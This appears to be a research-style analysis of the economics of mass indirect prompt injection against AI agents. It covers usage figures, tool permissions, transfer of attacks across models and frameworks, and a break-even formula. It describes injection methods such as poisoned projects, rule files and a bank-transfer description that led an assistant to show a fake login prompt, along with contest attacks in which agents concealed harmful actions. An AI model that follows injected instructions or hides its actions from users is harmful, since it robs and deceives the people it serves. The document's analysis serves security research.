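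Codex's user numbers give an indirect estimate of Claude Code's. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), Codex started the year with about 600,000 weekly users and stayed under 1 million in the first quarter, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. Claude Code would then have had at least 2.4 million users, and at least 4 million if Codex was close to 1 million. Claude Code's annualised revenue grew from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June. If its number of users grew as fast as its revenue, it reached 13 to 22 million. That assumption is generous, because existing customers may have spent more.

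By the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was just over $40 billion, although OpenAI had far more users. The number of users better indicates how many people a mass attacker could rob. Revenue roughly indicates how much work the agents do, and therefore how often they might read a payload.

### Businesses and seats

OpenAI also says that 2.5 million businesses use its products. That number includes businesses that only use the chatbot, and it doesn't show how many of their employees use them. Anthropic has 11,900 customers who spend more than $100,000, which rules out casual trials, but a customer can spend that much on access to a model without using any of Anthropic's own agents. Rijo reports that in companies with Claude Enterprise, the average user who doesn't write code costs less than $75 a month. A company that buys 10,000 seats may have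 far fewer employees giving real work to agents.

The highest adoption figure in circulation is OpenAI's claim that 98% of its employees use Codex agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every number behind the claim comes from the company. The underlying study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), reports lower and more uneven adoption among people with personal accounts and in outside organisations than among OpenAI's staff. According to the study, OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much AI they use, so the 98% is a poor guide to any other company.

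Johnston and colleagues also found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. If 10% of 35 million users ran exactly three and everyone else ran one, there would be 42 million agents. The extra 7 million would give an attacker more exposures but no more victims, because a user's three agents usually lead to the same bank account. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer tasks usually involve more reading by the agent and a lower chance that somebody is watching it.

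Agents are also getting harder to separate from chatbots. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot, so that a user can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. If the company later announces a single user count for the merged product, most of the people counted may never have let it act on their behalf.

### Browser and shopping agents

A browser agent operates websites as a person would, by clicking and typing. In principle, websites could count these agents from their own traffic. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, reported that 38.7% of the million most popular sites received visits from AI bots in 2024, and that such bots accounted for 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites both figures, but on a later page misstates the first as 38.7% of all web traffic. The correct figure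 is a share of sites, and it includes a site even if only one in a million of its visits comes from a bot.

Neither figure measures browser agents. Both include crawlers, which copy pages to train models or build search indexes and don't act on a user's behalf. Most browser agents look like ordinary visitors. Wang and colleagues built a test website, turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, and told seven agents to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is on its list of bots that identify themselves. The other six (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern) finished their tasks. Claude for Chrome and Comet run on the user's own computer, so their traffic comes from a home connection and a normal browser.

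The researchers trained a program to recognise agents by how they type, scroll and move the mouse, and it identified all seven. A large shop could use a similar program to better estimate what fraction of its customers are agents. The program would need more testing first, since the only humans in the experiment were 56 students at one university.

Even a good count would soon be out of date. OpenAI began retiring Atlas in July, two months after the study came out. The experiment also shows only that these agents can shop, not whether their owners give them a card to shop with.

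### Why model shares differ from product shares

Suppose three agent products have 10 million, 6 million and 4 million users. The largest splits its users evenly between two models, and the other two products share a third model. The largest product then has half the market, but each of its models has only a quarter, while the third model has half. An attacker whose payload depends on the product would reach the most users through the largest product, but one whose payload depends on the model would reach the most through the model the two smaller products share.

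OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots (its new always-on assistants) all run on one agent framework, the software that passes material to the model and carries out its instructions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published this framework as open source, so other companies can build products on it. At the same event, OpenAI introduced a way for people to use their ChatGPT subscription inside 16 other companies' products, though Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) counts about 15. Shipper also compares Dots to rivals such as OpenClaw, Grok Bots and Muse. A person who uses an OpenAI model through one of these partners could count as a user of the partner, of OpenAI, or of both.

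OpenAI sells several models. In September it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, so customers have good reason to split between them.

Anthropic's model share is probably larger than its product share, because most of its revenue comes from selling access to its models, including to companies that build their own agents. Claude Code's $14 billion in June was about a fifth of the company's total at the end of July.

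If OpenAI had 35 million agent users and Claude Code had between 2.4 and 22 million, OpenAI had between 61% and 94% of the two together. Its share of the whole market must be lower, because that calculation leaves out every other company, and people who use both products count twice. Calculating any single model's share would require usage figures broken down by model as well as by product. Finding out whether agents on one model also share its weaknesses would take experiments.

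### What agents have permission to do

The best evidence on authority comes from the tools that people connect to their agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Experts who checked samples agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

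Action tools made up 36% of the tools developers published. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools that work in open-ended settings, such as a web browser or a whole computer, accounted for 45% of downloads over the period.

So agents are increasingly able to act, but action tools' 65% share of downloads doesn't measure the share of agents that can act. If every agent had five tools for reading and five for acting, half of the downloads would be action tools and all of the agents could act. If one agent had 65 action tools and 35 others had one reading tool each, action tools would be 65% of downloads, but under 3% of agents could act.

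Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages to download records. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine each day may download the same package every time, while a tool that a user switches on inside the Claude chatbot never appears in the download records. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what companies rely on. The sample also leans heavily towards programmers, with computing and mathematics accounting for 92% of the downloads, compared with about 30% of queries to Comet, the browser agent.

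Most of the action tools do things like edit files, which gives a thief nothing to sell, but some can move money. PayPal and Stripe publish official tools, and a Coinbase tool lets an agent send cryptocurrency. Stein found that tools for financial transactions were growing fast, and tracked them in a trial project with Britain's financial authorities. Among tools used worldwide for high-stakes work, the most downloaded package manages Google Workspace accounts, including permissions and email. An agent that can send its owner's email may be worth more to a thief than one with a $20 spending limit.

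Stein also cites earlier reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such thefts would show that some agents already control large sums, but not that an attacker can rob many people with one payload.

Researchers who study how people use agents are right to distinguish permission granted from permission used, because a user who connects a payment tool and never buys anything hasn't adopted agent shopping. The distinction matters much less to an attacker, since a payload can call a tool that the owner has forgotten about. But the attacker does need the permission to be complete. An agent with a Google Drive tool can't open anything in Drive until its user supplies a login, so a count of installed tools includes some that give the agent no authority.

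### When a person has to approve

Knowing which tools an agent has doesn't tell us whether it must ask before using them. Claude Code, for example, can stop for permission or run without prompts, depending on its settings. Two people using the same product with the same tools can therefore give an attacker very different opportunities.

Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. In it, 68% of deployers typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. If the 68% refers to those 86 people, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. The respondents were also professionals who build agents for organisations, and someone who installs Codex at home may be more careless.

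A ten-step limit stops only some thefts. The simulated bank transfer that Carlini and colleagues tried took 18 steps, so an agent with this limit would have had to stop partway, but an agent with a cryptocurrency tool could send money in one step. Requiring the user to confirm every payment would protect better than a step limit, and a spending limit would cap the loss when the user approves a false charge. Stein's data can't show how common these two safeguards are, because both are settings of the agent or the payment service, not features of the tool.

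People are also less likely to be watching agents work. 凤凰网 reports that Codex tasks now continue after the user closes the computer, and that outside events can start automated tasks in ChatGPT. At launch, though, only customers on two of the more expensive plans could use the always-on Dots.

### Low and high values

The table gives ranges for late 2026. An asterisk marks a value that no source supports. The high value for OpenAI assumes that it kept adding users until early December at its pace from late August to late September. The high value for agents with something to steal assumes that every developer using Codex in June, about 80% of its users, had a password or key within the agent's reach, and that the same was true of agents in general. The values for payments are guesses.

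| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of OpenAI's agents | 35 million | 60 million* |
| Weekly users of Claude Code (inferred) | 2.4 million | 22 million* |
| Weekly users of all agents that can act | 35 million | 100 million* |
| OpenAI's share of all agent users | 35%* | 94%* |
| Share of agents on the most common model | 10%* | 90%* |
| Agents with payments, credentials or data a thief could turn into money (*A*) | 5%* | 80%* |
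| Agents that can pay without asking | 0.1%* | 10%* |
| Organisations' agents without a tight limit on steps | 22% | 42% |

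## Experiments on whether one injection works on many agents

Usage figures don't show what fraction of agents, *h*, a single payload could work on. *h* can be well below the leading product's market share, because that product's users choose different models and settings, or well above it, because agents from rival companies may share a weakness. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack, hidden in the source code of a software library, that made both Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's commands.

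The products themselves overlap. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, found over two dozen others in active development in July 2026. Alibaba built its Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI, so the two competing products share software, though each company has its own models. Databricks has released a program that uses Claude Code, Codex and Cursor interchangeably.

Researchers measure this overlap through *transfer*, which is how often an attack that worked on one agent also works on another.

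### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which members of the public attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then tried 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou put the share of attacks that transferred from one model to another at 15% to 50%. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. In many of these attacks the attacker typed directly to the agent, so the figures cover both direct and indirect injection.

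The next contest tested only indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

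The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to reach many models may therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one, even if few people use it. That takes more work, since participants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5, compared with about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

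Part of this asymmetry arises because some models fall for more attacks than others, as a smaller test shows. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and injection, using copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site, which happened in 948 of 3,780 runs. GPT-5 fell for 80 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, and 71 of these worked on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 43% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 would also have beaten DeepSeek-R1, because 43% of all 630 did. The actual figure is about twice that, so the models share weaknesses.

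The contest probably overstates transfer between models. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, so some attacks in the collection had already worked on several models. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Within and between model families

The best figures for comparing families come from coding agents. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) made 384 poisoned software projects, each of which had succeeded against one of four agent products, then tested every project on the other products and on 12 models in all. The payloads are malicious code that runs while the agent does its normal work, not instructions to the agent, so the experiment tests whether agents notice danger more than whether they obey injected instructions.

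The table adds up their results for payloads that steal data, destroy files, alter records or install a back door. The agent framework stays the same in each row.

| Payloads built for | Success on the same developer's other models | Success on other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna (98 payloads) | 73% on both | 26% to 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (88 payloads) | 26% and 35% | 52% to 63% |

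The GPT payloads transferred best to other GPT models, as one would expect if models in the same family share weaknesses. The Claude payloads transferred less well to other Claude models than to most competitors' models, because the other Claude models were harder to attack. Transfer seems to depend at least as much on the second model's resistance as on whether the two models belong to the same family.

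One reason the same injection can work on models from one family is that developers train them with similar formats for separating the user's words from other text. Some injections imitate these formats, and *ChatInject* (2025) found that such attacks transferred better between models with more similar formats.

Other attacks barely transfer between models. *NameTrap* (2026) tested misleading variable names that lead coding agents to write insecure programs. One set of names worked in 35% of runs on one model and in 0% to 5% on nine others. When an attack depends on behavior specific to one model, *h* is little more than that model's share.

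### The same model in different software

Yang and colleagues also changed the framework while holding the model fixed, and average success moved by at most 9 percentage points. It moved by 22 to 31 points when they changed the model instead. They concluded that the model largely determines an agent's security.

In a July 2026 test, however, an injection's success depended on the coding tool. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack that gets coding agents to copy a project's passwords into its source code. The same Claude Sonnet model complied inside Cursor and Antigravity but refused inside Claude Code. The researchers tried eleven combinations of tool and model. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor and Antigravity leaked the passwords with three models each, while Claude Code refused with every model it ran.

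Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, also found that success rates varied widely. They hid instructions in a rule file, which tells a coding agent how to work on a project, to make the agent use an attacker's package in place of a well-known one. They refined the wording on one framework, then tested it on five others running the same model, changing only the package names. The attack worked 72% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 16% to 98% depending on the framework and the package.

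These results are compatible if the framework matters more in some attacks than in others. The framework determines which files to load and which to present as trusted instructions, so it matters a great deal when the payload is in one of those files. When malicious code is in an ordinary project, any framework will run it unless the model detects a problem. Averages can also hide differences between frameworks, since one that stops some payloads but not others may look no safer than the rest.

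Agents that use different models can also share a weakness if they run the same software. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with four models. Once an add-on containing an attacker's program was in place, the harmful action occurred at least 77% of the time with every model, mostly because the program ran without the model having to assess it. For this kind of attack, *h* depends on OpenClaw's market share and hardly at all on which models its users choose.

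An agent's tools and instructions seem to matter less than one might expect. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested attacks that people had written for an email assistant on a coding agent with a different task and different tools. The unchanged attacks worked 37% of the time.

### How long a payload lasts

An attacker can reuse a working payload only until an update stops it. Dziemian and colleagues also reran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that drop occurred because participants had built some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

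In the poisoned projects, updating Claude Code from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 stopped most of the data-stealing payloads built for the older version but made the agent no more resistant to those built for the other three products. Only two of the 14 payloads that had beaten Opus 4.8 worked with Opus 5, while 20 of the 60 that had beaten the other products worked with each version. The Chinese model GLM became more resistant to both kinds. Only 20 of the 96 payloads that had beaten OpenClaw with GLM-5.2 worked with GLM-5.3, and payloads built for other products also failed more often.

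An attack that fails after a model update may have failed for another reason. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten. Some attacks also keep working after an update. The AI Now Institute's attack worked on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5. *REPRO* (2026), which studied ways to make chatbots break their rules, noted that attacks on older models often worked on newer ones with little change, but didn't measure how often.

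Attackers can also revise a payload that has stopped working. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, similar to the 1.6% for payloads from real web pages. When an automated attacker could make up to 64 attempts at each task, revising the text between attempts, success rose to between 31% and 95%. In 28% of tasks the attacker succeeded against all seven models, but with a separately revised payload for each. This shows that the models share a weakness, but only a payload that works on more than one of them raises *h*.

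A payload may also outlast the session in which an agent reads it. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents that keep notes for later use. Attacks on Claude Opus succeeded 18% of the time, but the payload stayed in its notes 93% of the time. If the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the payload too.

### Working out *h*

Suppose agent type *j* has a share *s*ⱼ of all agents, and a payload built for type *i* transfers to type *j* at a rate *t*ᵢⱼ. On average, the fraction of agents it can work on is

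*h*ᵢ = *s*₁*t*ᵢ₁ + *s*₂*t*ᵢ₂ + *s*₃*t*ᵢ₃ + …

Suppose Codex has 60% of agents, Claude Code 30% and OpenClaw 10%. These shares are invented. The transfer rates come from Yang and colleagues and are for data-stealing payloads, with each product running the model they used to build the attacks.

| Payload built for | Works on Codex | Works on Claude Code | Works on OpenClaw | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
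| Codex | 100% | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 100% | 86% | 81% |
| OpenClaw | 68% | 32% | 100% | 61% |

For the first row, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about 0.75. A payload built for Claude Code reaches more agents than one built for Codex, even though Codex has twice Claude Code's market share. But Yang and colleagues spent about two thirds more on each data-stealing payload that beat Claude Code than on each one that beat Codex.

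The difference between 75% and 81% is too small to rely on. The 71% in the table comes from 10 successes in 14 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 92%. That uncertainty alone means the 81% could be anywhere from 64% to 94%.

The example also assumes that all users of a product run the same model. If each product's users were instead split evenly among the three models Yang and colleagues tested from its usual developer, *h* would fall to 61% for a Codex payload and 62% for a Claude Code one. If payloads did not transfer between models, *h* would be 20% for a Codex payload, one third of Codex's 60%.

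Criminals can, however, choose a payload that works better than average. Of the 14 built for Claude Code, 10 worked on Codex and 12 on OpenClaw, so at least eight must have worked on all three. A criminal who tested all 14 and kept one of those eight would have an *h* of 100% in the original example. The same market shares are therefore consistent with an *h* anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on the attack and on how users set up their agents.

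A high *h* also does not mean that most attempts succeed, since each exposure may still fail. *INFUSE* (2026) tested the same injections across several models and found success rates from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 42% for a small Gemini model. An estimate of a criminal's income needs both *h* and the success rate, but the success rate must be measured only on agents on which the payload can work. Otherwise, agents that always resist the payload are counted twice, once in *h* and again in the success rate.

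### What laboratory success rates leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the payload where the agent was sure to read it. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured separately how often coding agents opened a poisoned file, and found that the user's task and wording affected the outcome. Attacks worked best when the user asked the agent to run a project's tests. Contest participants could also see the whole conversation before writing the injection, which a mass attacker can't do. Korgul and colleagues found that even slight tailoring to the user's task raised success from 3% to 19% on one task and 7% to 17% on another.

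Injections can succeed less often in more realistic work. The hidden instructions that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested worked 79% of the time when agents wrote short programs from scratch, but in only 8 of 43 tasks (19%) that changed existing projects. The researchers suggest that the surrounding code made the agents less likely to follow the instructions. They had turned off the agents' requests for confirmation.

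An attack that succeeds in the laboratory often wouldn't earn any money. In one contest scenario, the attacker won by getting an agent to mark an important email as read. In *BrowseSafe++*, the revised attacks beat Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of the tasks where they only had to change its answer, but on 8% of those where they had to make it change something in an application. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 81% and 29%. A thief usually needs the agent to act, for example by making a payment or sending a file, so the lower rates are more relevant. An agent that is fooled may still not complete the attack. In 33 of 87 tasks, Claude Code tried to use the attacker's package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to the real one.

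Providers may also block a payload once they have seen it. This should be easier than recognising a new one, and a provider can protect all its customers at once. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off their filters for the contest, so its results don't show how many attacks those filters would have stopped. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 malicious rule files and 100 harmless ones. The most balanced detector caught 79 of the malicious files but also flagged 11 of the harmless ones. After researchers demonstrated attacks on three companies' coding agents in 2026, Anthropic released several patches and Google changed which material its agent trusts when it runs unattended, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*.

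None of these experiments measured how many agents an attacker could rob with a payload before a provider noticed. Gray Swan's newer contests may show how agents perform with their normal protections. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest several times this year and added a three-week challenge against agent products as people actually use them.

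## Estimating when large-scale injection would pay

A payload that works on most agents can still lose money, because profit also depends on how many agents read it before somebody blocks it, how many of those have anything worth stealing, and what the attack cost. Combining them in one formula gives a break-even threshold for agents. Several of these quantities are guesses, so the formula is more useful for finding which guesses matter than for predicting when large-scale injection will become profitable.

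### The break-even formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Agents in use | to be worked out |
| *r* | Exposures per agent before somebody blocks the payload | 0.001 |
| *h* | Share of agents on which the payload can work | 0.5 |
| *p* | Share of exposures that succeed on those agents | 0.02 |
| *A* | Share of agents with something a thief can turn into money | 5% or 50% |
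| *V* | Income from one success | $200 |
| *c* | Cost of one exposure | $0.01 |
| *F* | Fixed cost of preparing the attack | $50,000 |

An exposure earns money only if the payload can work on that agent, does work this time, and finds something to steal. If these three things are independent, the target density is

*d* = *hpA*.

The average exposure then brings in *dV* and costs *c*, so the attacker gains from it only if

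*dV* > *c*.

This is Herley's density condition in different symbols. Herley defines the gain *G* as net of the attempt's cost *C*, so *V* = *G* + *C*. Substituting *G* + *C* for *V* and *C* for *c* gives *d*(*G* + *C*) > *C*, or *d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

An attacker who meets this condition still has to recover the fixed cost. The payload gets *Nr* exposures in total, so the attack breaks even when

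*Nr*(*dV* − *c*) > *F*, or *N* > *F*/[*r*(*dV* − *c*)].

With the assumed values in the table, this gives the following thresholds:

| Case | Average profit per exposure | Exposures needed | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 5% | 9 cents | 556,000 | 556 million |
| *A* = 50% | 99 cents | 51,000 | 51 million |
| *A* = 50%, but *h* = 0.25 | 49 cents | 102,000 | 102 million |
| *A* = 50%, but *F* = $5,000 | 99 cents | 5,100 | 5 million |

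Raising authority from 5% to 50% lowers the threshold elevenfold. Each exposure costs one cent and brings in 10 cents at 5% authority or 100 cents at 50%, so the net income per exposure rises from 9 cents to 99.

Usage figures suggest that in late 2026 between 35 million and 100 million people were using agents that can act. On these assumptions, the attack would lose money if one agent in twenty had something to steal, and might be profitable if half of them did. Either way, the attacker needs fewer than 300 successful thefts to recover $50,000, but has to target far more agents than that because few will read the payload and few of those readings will lead to a theft.

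### Replacing assumptions with prices

The $50,000 figure for the fixed cost is probably too high by now. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of automated attacks, measures the cost of writing a payload in ten-thousandths of a dollar, but that figure excludes much of the work of learning what to write.

Criminals can also rent tools. The injection tools that Proofpoint found start at $150 a month, which puts the threshold at 1.7 million agents with 5% authority, or about 150,000 with 50%. Enterprise Security Tech describes a more expensive kit, Stanley, which sells for $2,000 to $6,000 and steals passwords through a fake Chrome extension. At $6,000, the threshold is 67 million agents with 5% authority, or 6 million with 50%. A campaign costs more than the rent, though, because a tool that only writes payloads doesn't put them in front of agents.

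The assumed cent per exposure is reasonable for email. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) cites a 2011 price of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails, or 0.01 to 0.05 cents each. Most recipients don't have an agent that reads their mail. If one in a hundred does, each exposure costs 1 to 5 cents.

Market share therefore affects the cost of each exposure as well as the number of exposures. With 5% authority, an exposure brings in 10 cents on average, so a spammer who pays 0.05 cents an email profits only if more than one recipient in 200 has an agent that reads the message. With 50% authority, the threshold falls to one in 2,000. Both shares are far smaller than any threshold proposed for the Mac. If the payload is on a public web page instead, each additional visit costs the attacker almost nothing.

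The income of $200 per success is harder to defend. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) lists bank logins at $200 to $500, but payment cards from only $5. TechRepublic's *What It Costs to Hire a Hacker on the Dark Web* gives $200 to more than $1,000 for a bank login, using prices from the security company DeepStrike. DeepStrike's *Dark Web Data Prices* takes its newer prices from SOCRadar, so the agreement between these lists is weak evidence. The lists also show asking prices, which may be higher than what buyers pay.

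Nurmi and colleagues collected about half a million listings from Genesis Market, where criminals sold access to infected computers until the FBI seized its website in 2023. The median price was $5. On another market, the median price of a single online account was $7. If hijacking an agent is worth $5, the threshold with 50% authority rises from 51 million agents to 3.3 billion. With 5% authority there is no threshold, because each exposure costs one cent and brings in a quarter of a cent.

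The success rate depends on what the attacker asks for. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested an agent that decides whether to buy or sell shares in 15 American companies. Planted commands changed its decision in 14% of runs, and false news in 62%. Reports that a chief executive had been arrested, or that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, worked every time. The agent is supposed to act on news, so a filter that looks for commands would miss these attacks.

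That 62% can't simply replace the 2% in the formula. The experiment used one inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, and counted any change in the agent's decision as a success, whether or not the attacker would make money. An attacker would also have to tailor false reports to each company, because reports written for one changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.

Nobody has measured *r*, the number of exposures per agent. An agent that reads 100 random pages a week from the 1.2 billion that Khodayari and colleagues searched would reach any particular page about once in 12 million weeks. An attacker who wants one agent in a thousand to read a payload must put it somewhere agents often look, such as an inbox, a popular software package or the top of a search page. The nine malicious add-ons on ClawdHub had about 6,880 downloads. That many exposures, at the example's 99 cents each, would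 earn about $6,800, enough to pay for the Stanley kit but not for a $50,000 attack.

### The input that matters most

The next table varies one input at a time from the example with 50% authority. The values for *r* are guesses. The lower success rate comes from Claude Opus 4.5 in the public contest and the higher one from Forever Security's tests with instruction files.

| Input | Values tried | Agents needed to break even |
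|---|---|---|
| Exposures per agent (*r*) | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 5.1 billion to 500,000 |
| Fixed cost (*F*) | $50,000 to $150 | 51 million to 150,000 |
| Success rate (*p*) | 0.5% to 90% | 208 million to 1.1 million |
| Income per success (*V*) | $5 to $500 | 3.3 billion to 20 million |
| Authority (*A*) | 5% to 80% | 556 million to 31 million |
| Homogeneity (*h*) | 20% to 100% | 128 million to 25 million |
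| Cost per exposure (*c*) | 5 cents to nothing | 53 million to 50 million |

Homogeneity, success rate, authority and income appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling any one of them has the same effect, but they differ in how uncertain they are. Uncertainty about *r* matters most, since plausible guesses for it move the threshold by a factor of 10,000. Among the inputs with some evidence behind them, uncertainty about fixed cost moves the threshold most, by a factor of more than 300.

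Homogeneity, the subject of the long debate over monoculture, changes the threshold only about fivefold. The cost per exposure hardly matters in this example, but it would if authority were 5%. Raising the cost from 1 cent to 5 cents would then increase the threshold from 556 million agents to 1 billion, and raising it to 10 cents would make a profit impossible.

The favourable extremes probably don't occur together. Other customers of a $150 tool are also using its payload, so providers will see it sooner and *r* will be lower. An attacker who pays more for a new method may get more exposures before anyone blocks it.

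### A two-cent bank transfer

In a test on a bank's assistant, one exposure to a payload cost €0.02. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe work by their security company, Blue41, for Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent that amount to a customer account and wrote the payload in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description too.

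In this controlled demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a false request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, which makes it more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The bank's existing filters caught a crude injection but missed one written to look like normal transaction data. Blue41 helped the bank secure the assistant, and they checked together that the changes worked. The attack was possible, but the test didn't measure how many customers would have given a thief their details.

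If a success had brought in €100, one viable target in 5,000 would have covered the €100 cost of 5,000 transfers. This bank is also an unusually uniform target. If every customer has the same assistant and some money in the account, *h* and *A* are both close to 1, and the density is almost the same as the success rate.

But the attacker pays for each transfer whether or not the assistant reads it. If one customer in ten asks about transactions while the transfer is still recent, each exposure costs €0.20 and the attacker needs one viable target in 500. The attack also succeeds only if the customer believes the message and the attacker gets the money out of the account.

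Fixed costs make the attack harder still. If one exposure in 1,000 succeeds and every transfer leads to an exposure, the average profit is 8 cents per transfer, so the thief needs 625,000 transfers to recover €50,000. Most banks would notice that many two-cent payments with odd descriptions. The thief would also need hundreds of thousands of account numbers. The method seems better suited to targeting a few wealthy customers than to a mass attack.

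### What the same effort earns elsewhere

Criminals who can break even on agents may still do better with something else. Let *R* be the profit that the same effort would earn elsewhere. The switching threshold is then

*N* > (*F* + *R*)/[*r*(*dV* − *c*)].

This has the same form as Nagaraj and Lee's magnet threshold, but here the alternative can be either an attack on a single victim or another mass attack.

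*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, September 2026) shows how good the alternative can be for attackers. It reconstructs a campaign from the attacker's server, which the security company Gambit recovered. One operator used three open-source AI programs to find weaknesses in online shops and break in. The operator typed 1,951 short prompts over 260 sessions, only a few for each target. Gambit counted at least 27 compromised companies in six days and more than 600,000 unexpired cards, all from two companies.

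The $25 is the average cost of scanning a target for weaknesses, whether or not the attack succeeded. Sela puts the AI fees for the whole campaign at $12,000 to $18,000, or about $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies broken into. The true cost per break-in is lower, because the operator had broken into at least tens of other companies since July.

No source reports what the operator earned. At the average price in Crowdfund Insider's *Global Stolen Payment Card Average $8* (2025), 600,000 cards would be worth $4.8 million. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 79% of the cards belonged to Americans, which would raise the total, since IT-Online puts the price of an American card at $11.51. But sellers discount bundles, and many stolen cards stop working before anyone uses them. Recorded Future, which sells fraud intelligence to banks,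 says that 75% of compromised cards are identified before any fraud occurs.

If the operator got only 50 cents a card, or $300,000 in total, and paid about $15,000 in fees, *R* is $285,000. In the example with 50% authority, the switching threshold is 338 million agents, compared with 51 million to break even. Cheaper injection tools that cut the fixed cost from $50,000 to $5,000 would lower the break-even threshold tenfold but the switching threshold only to 293 million, because the latter depends mostly on the card income the attacker gives up.

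The September campaign might have been lucky, since two companies supplied all the counted cards, but a second case makes luck less likely. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes an operator who took the card numbers from three payment companies in November. About 400,000 had not expired, and 185,000 came with security codes. The $3 covers only the search for weaknesses. Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026) reports that 24 runs of the scanning program Strix cost $75.77. Another program, Cairn, probably extracted the cards. Both campaigns used Strix and Cairn, so the same person may have been behind them. Operators who scanned a hundred shops and stole nothing would also be less likely to make the news.

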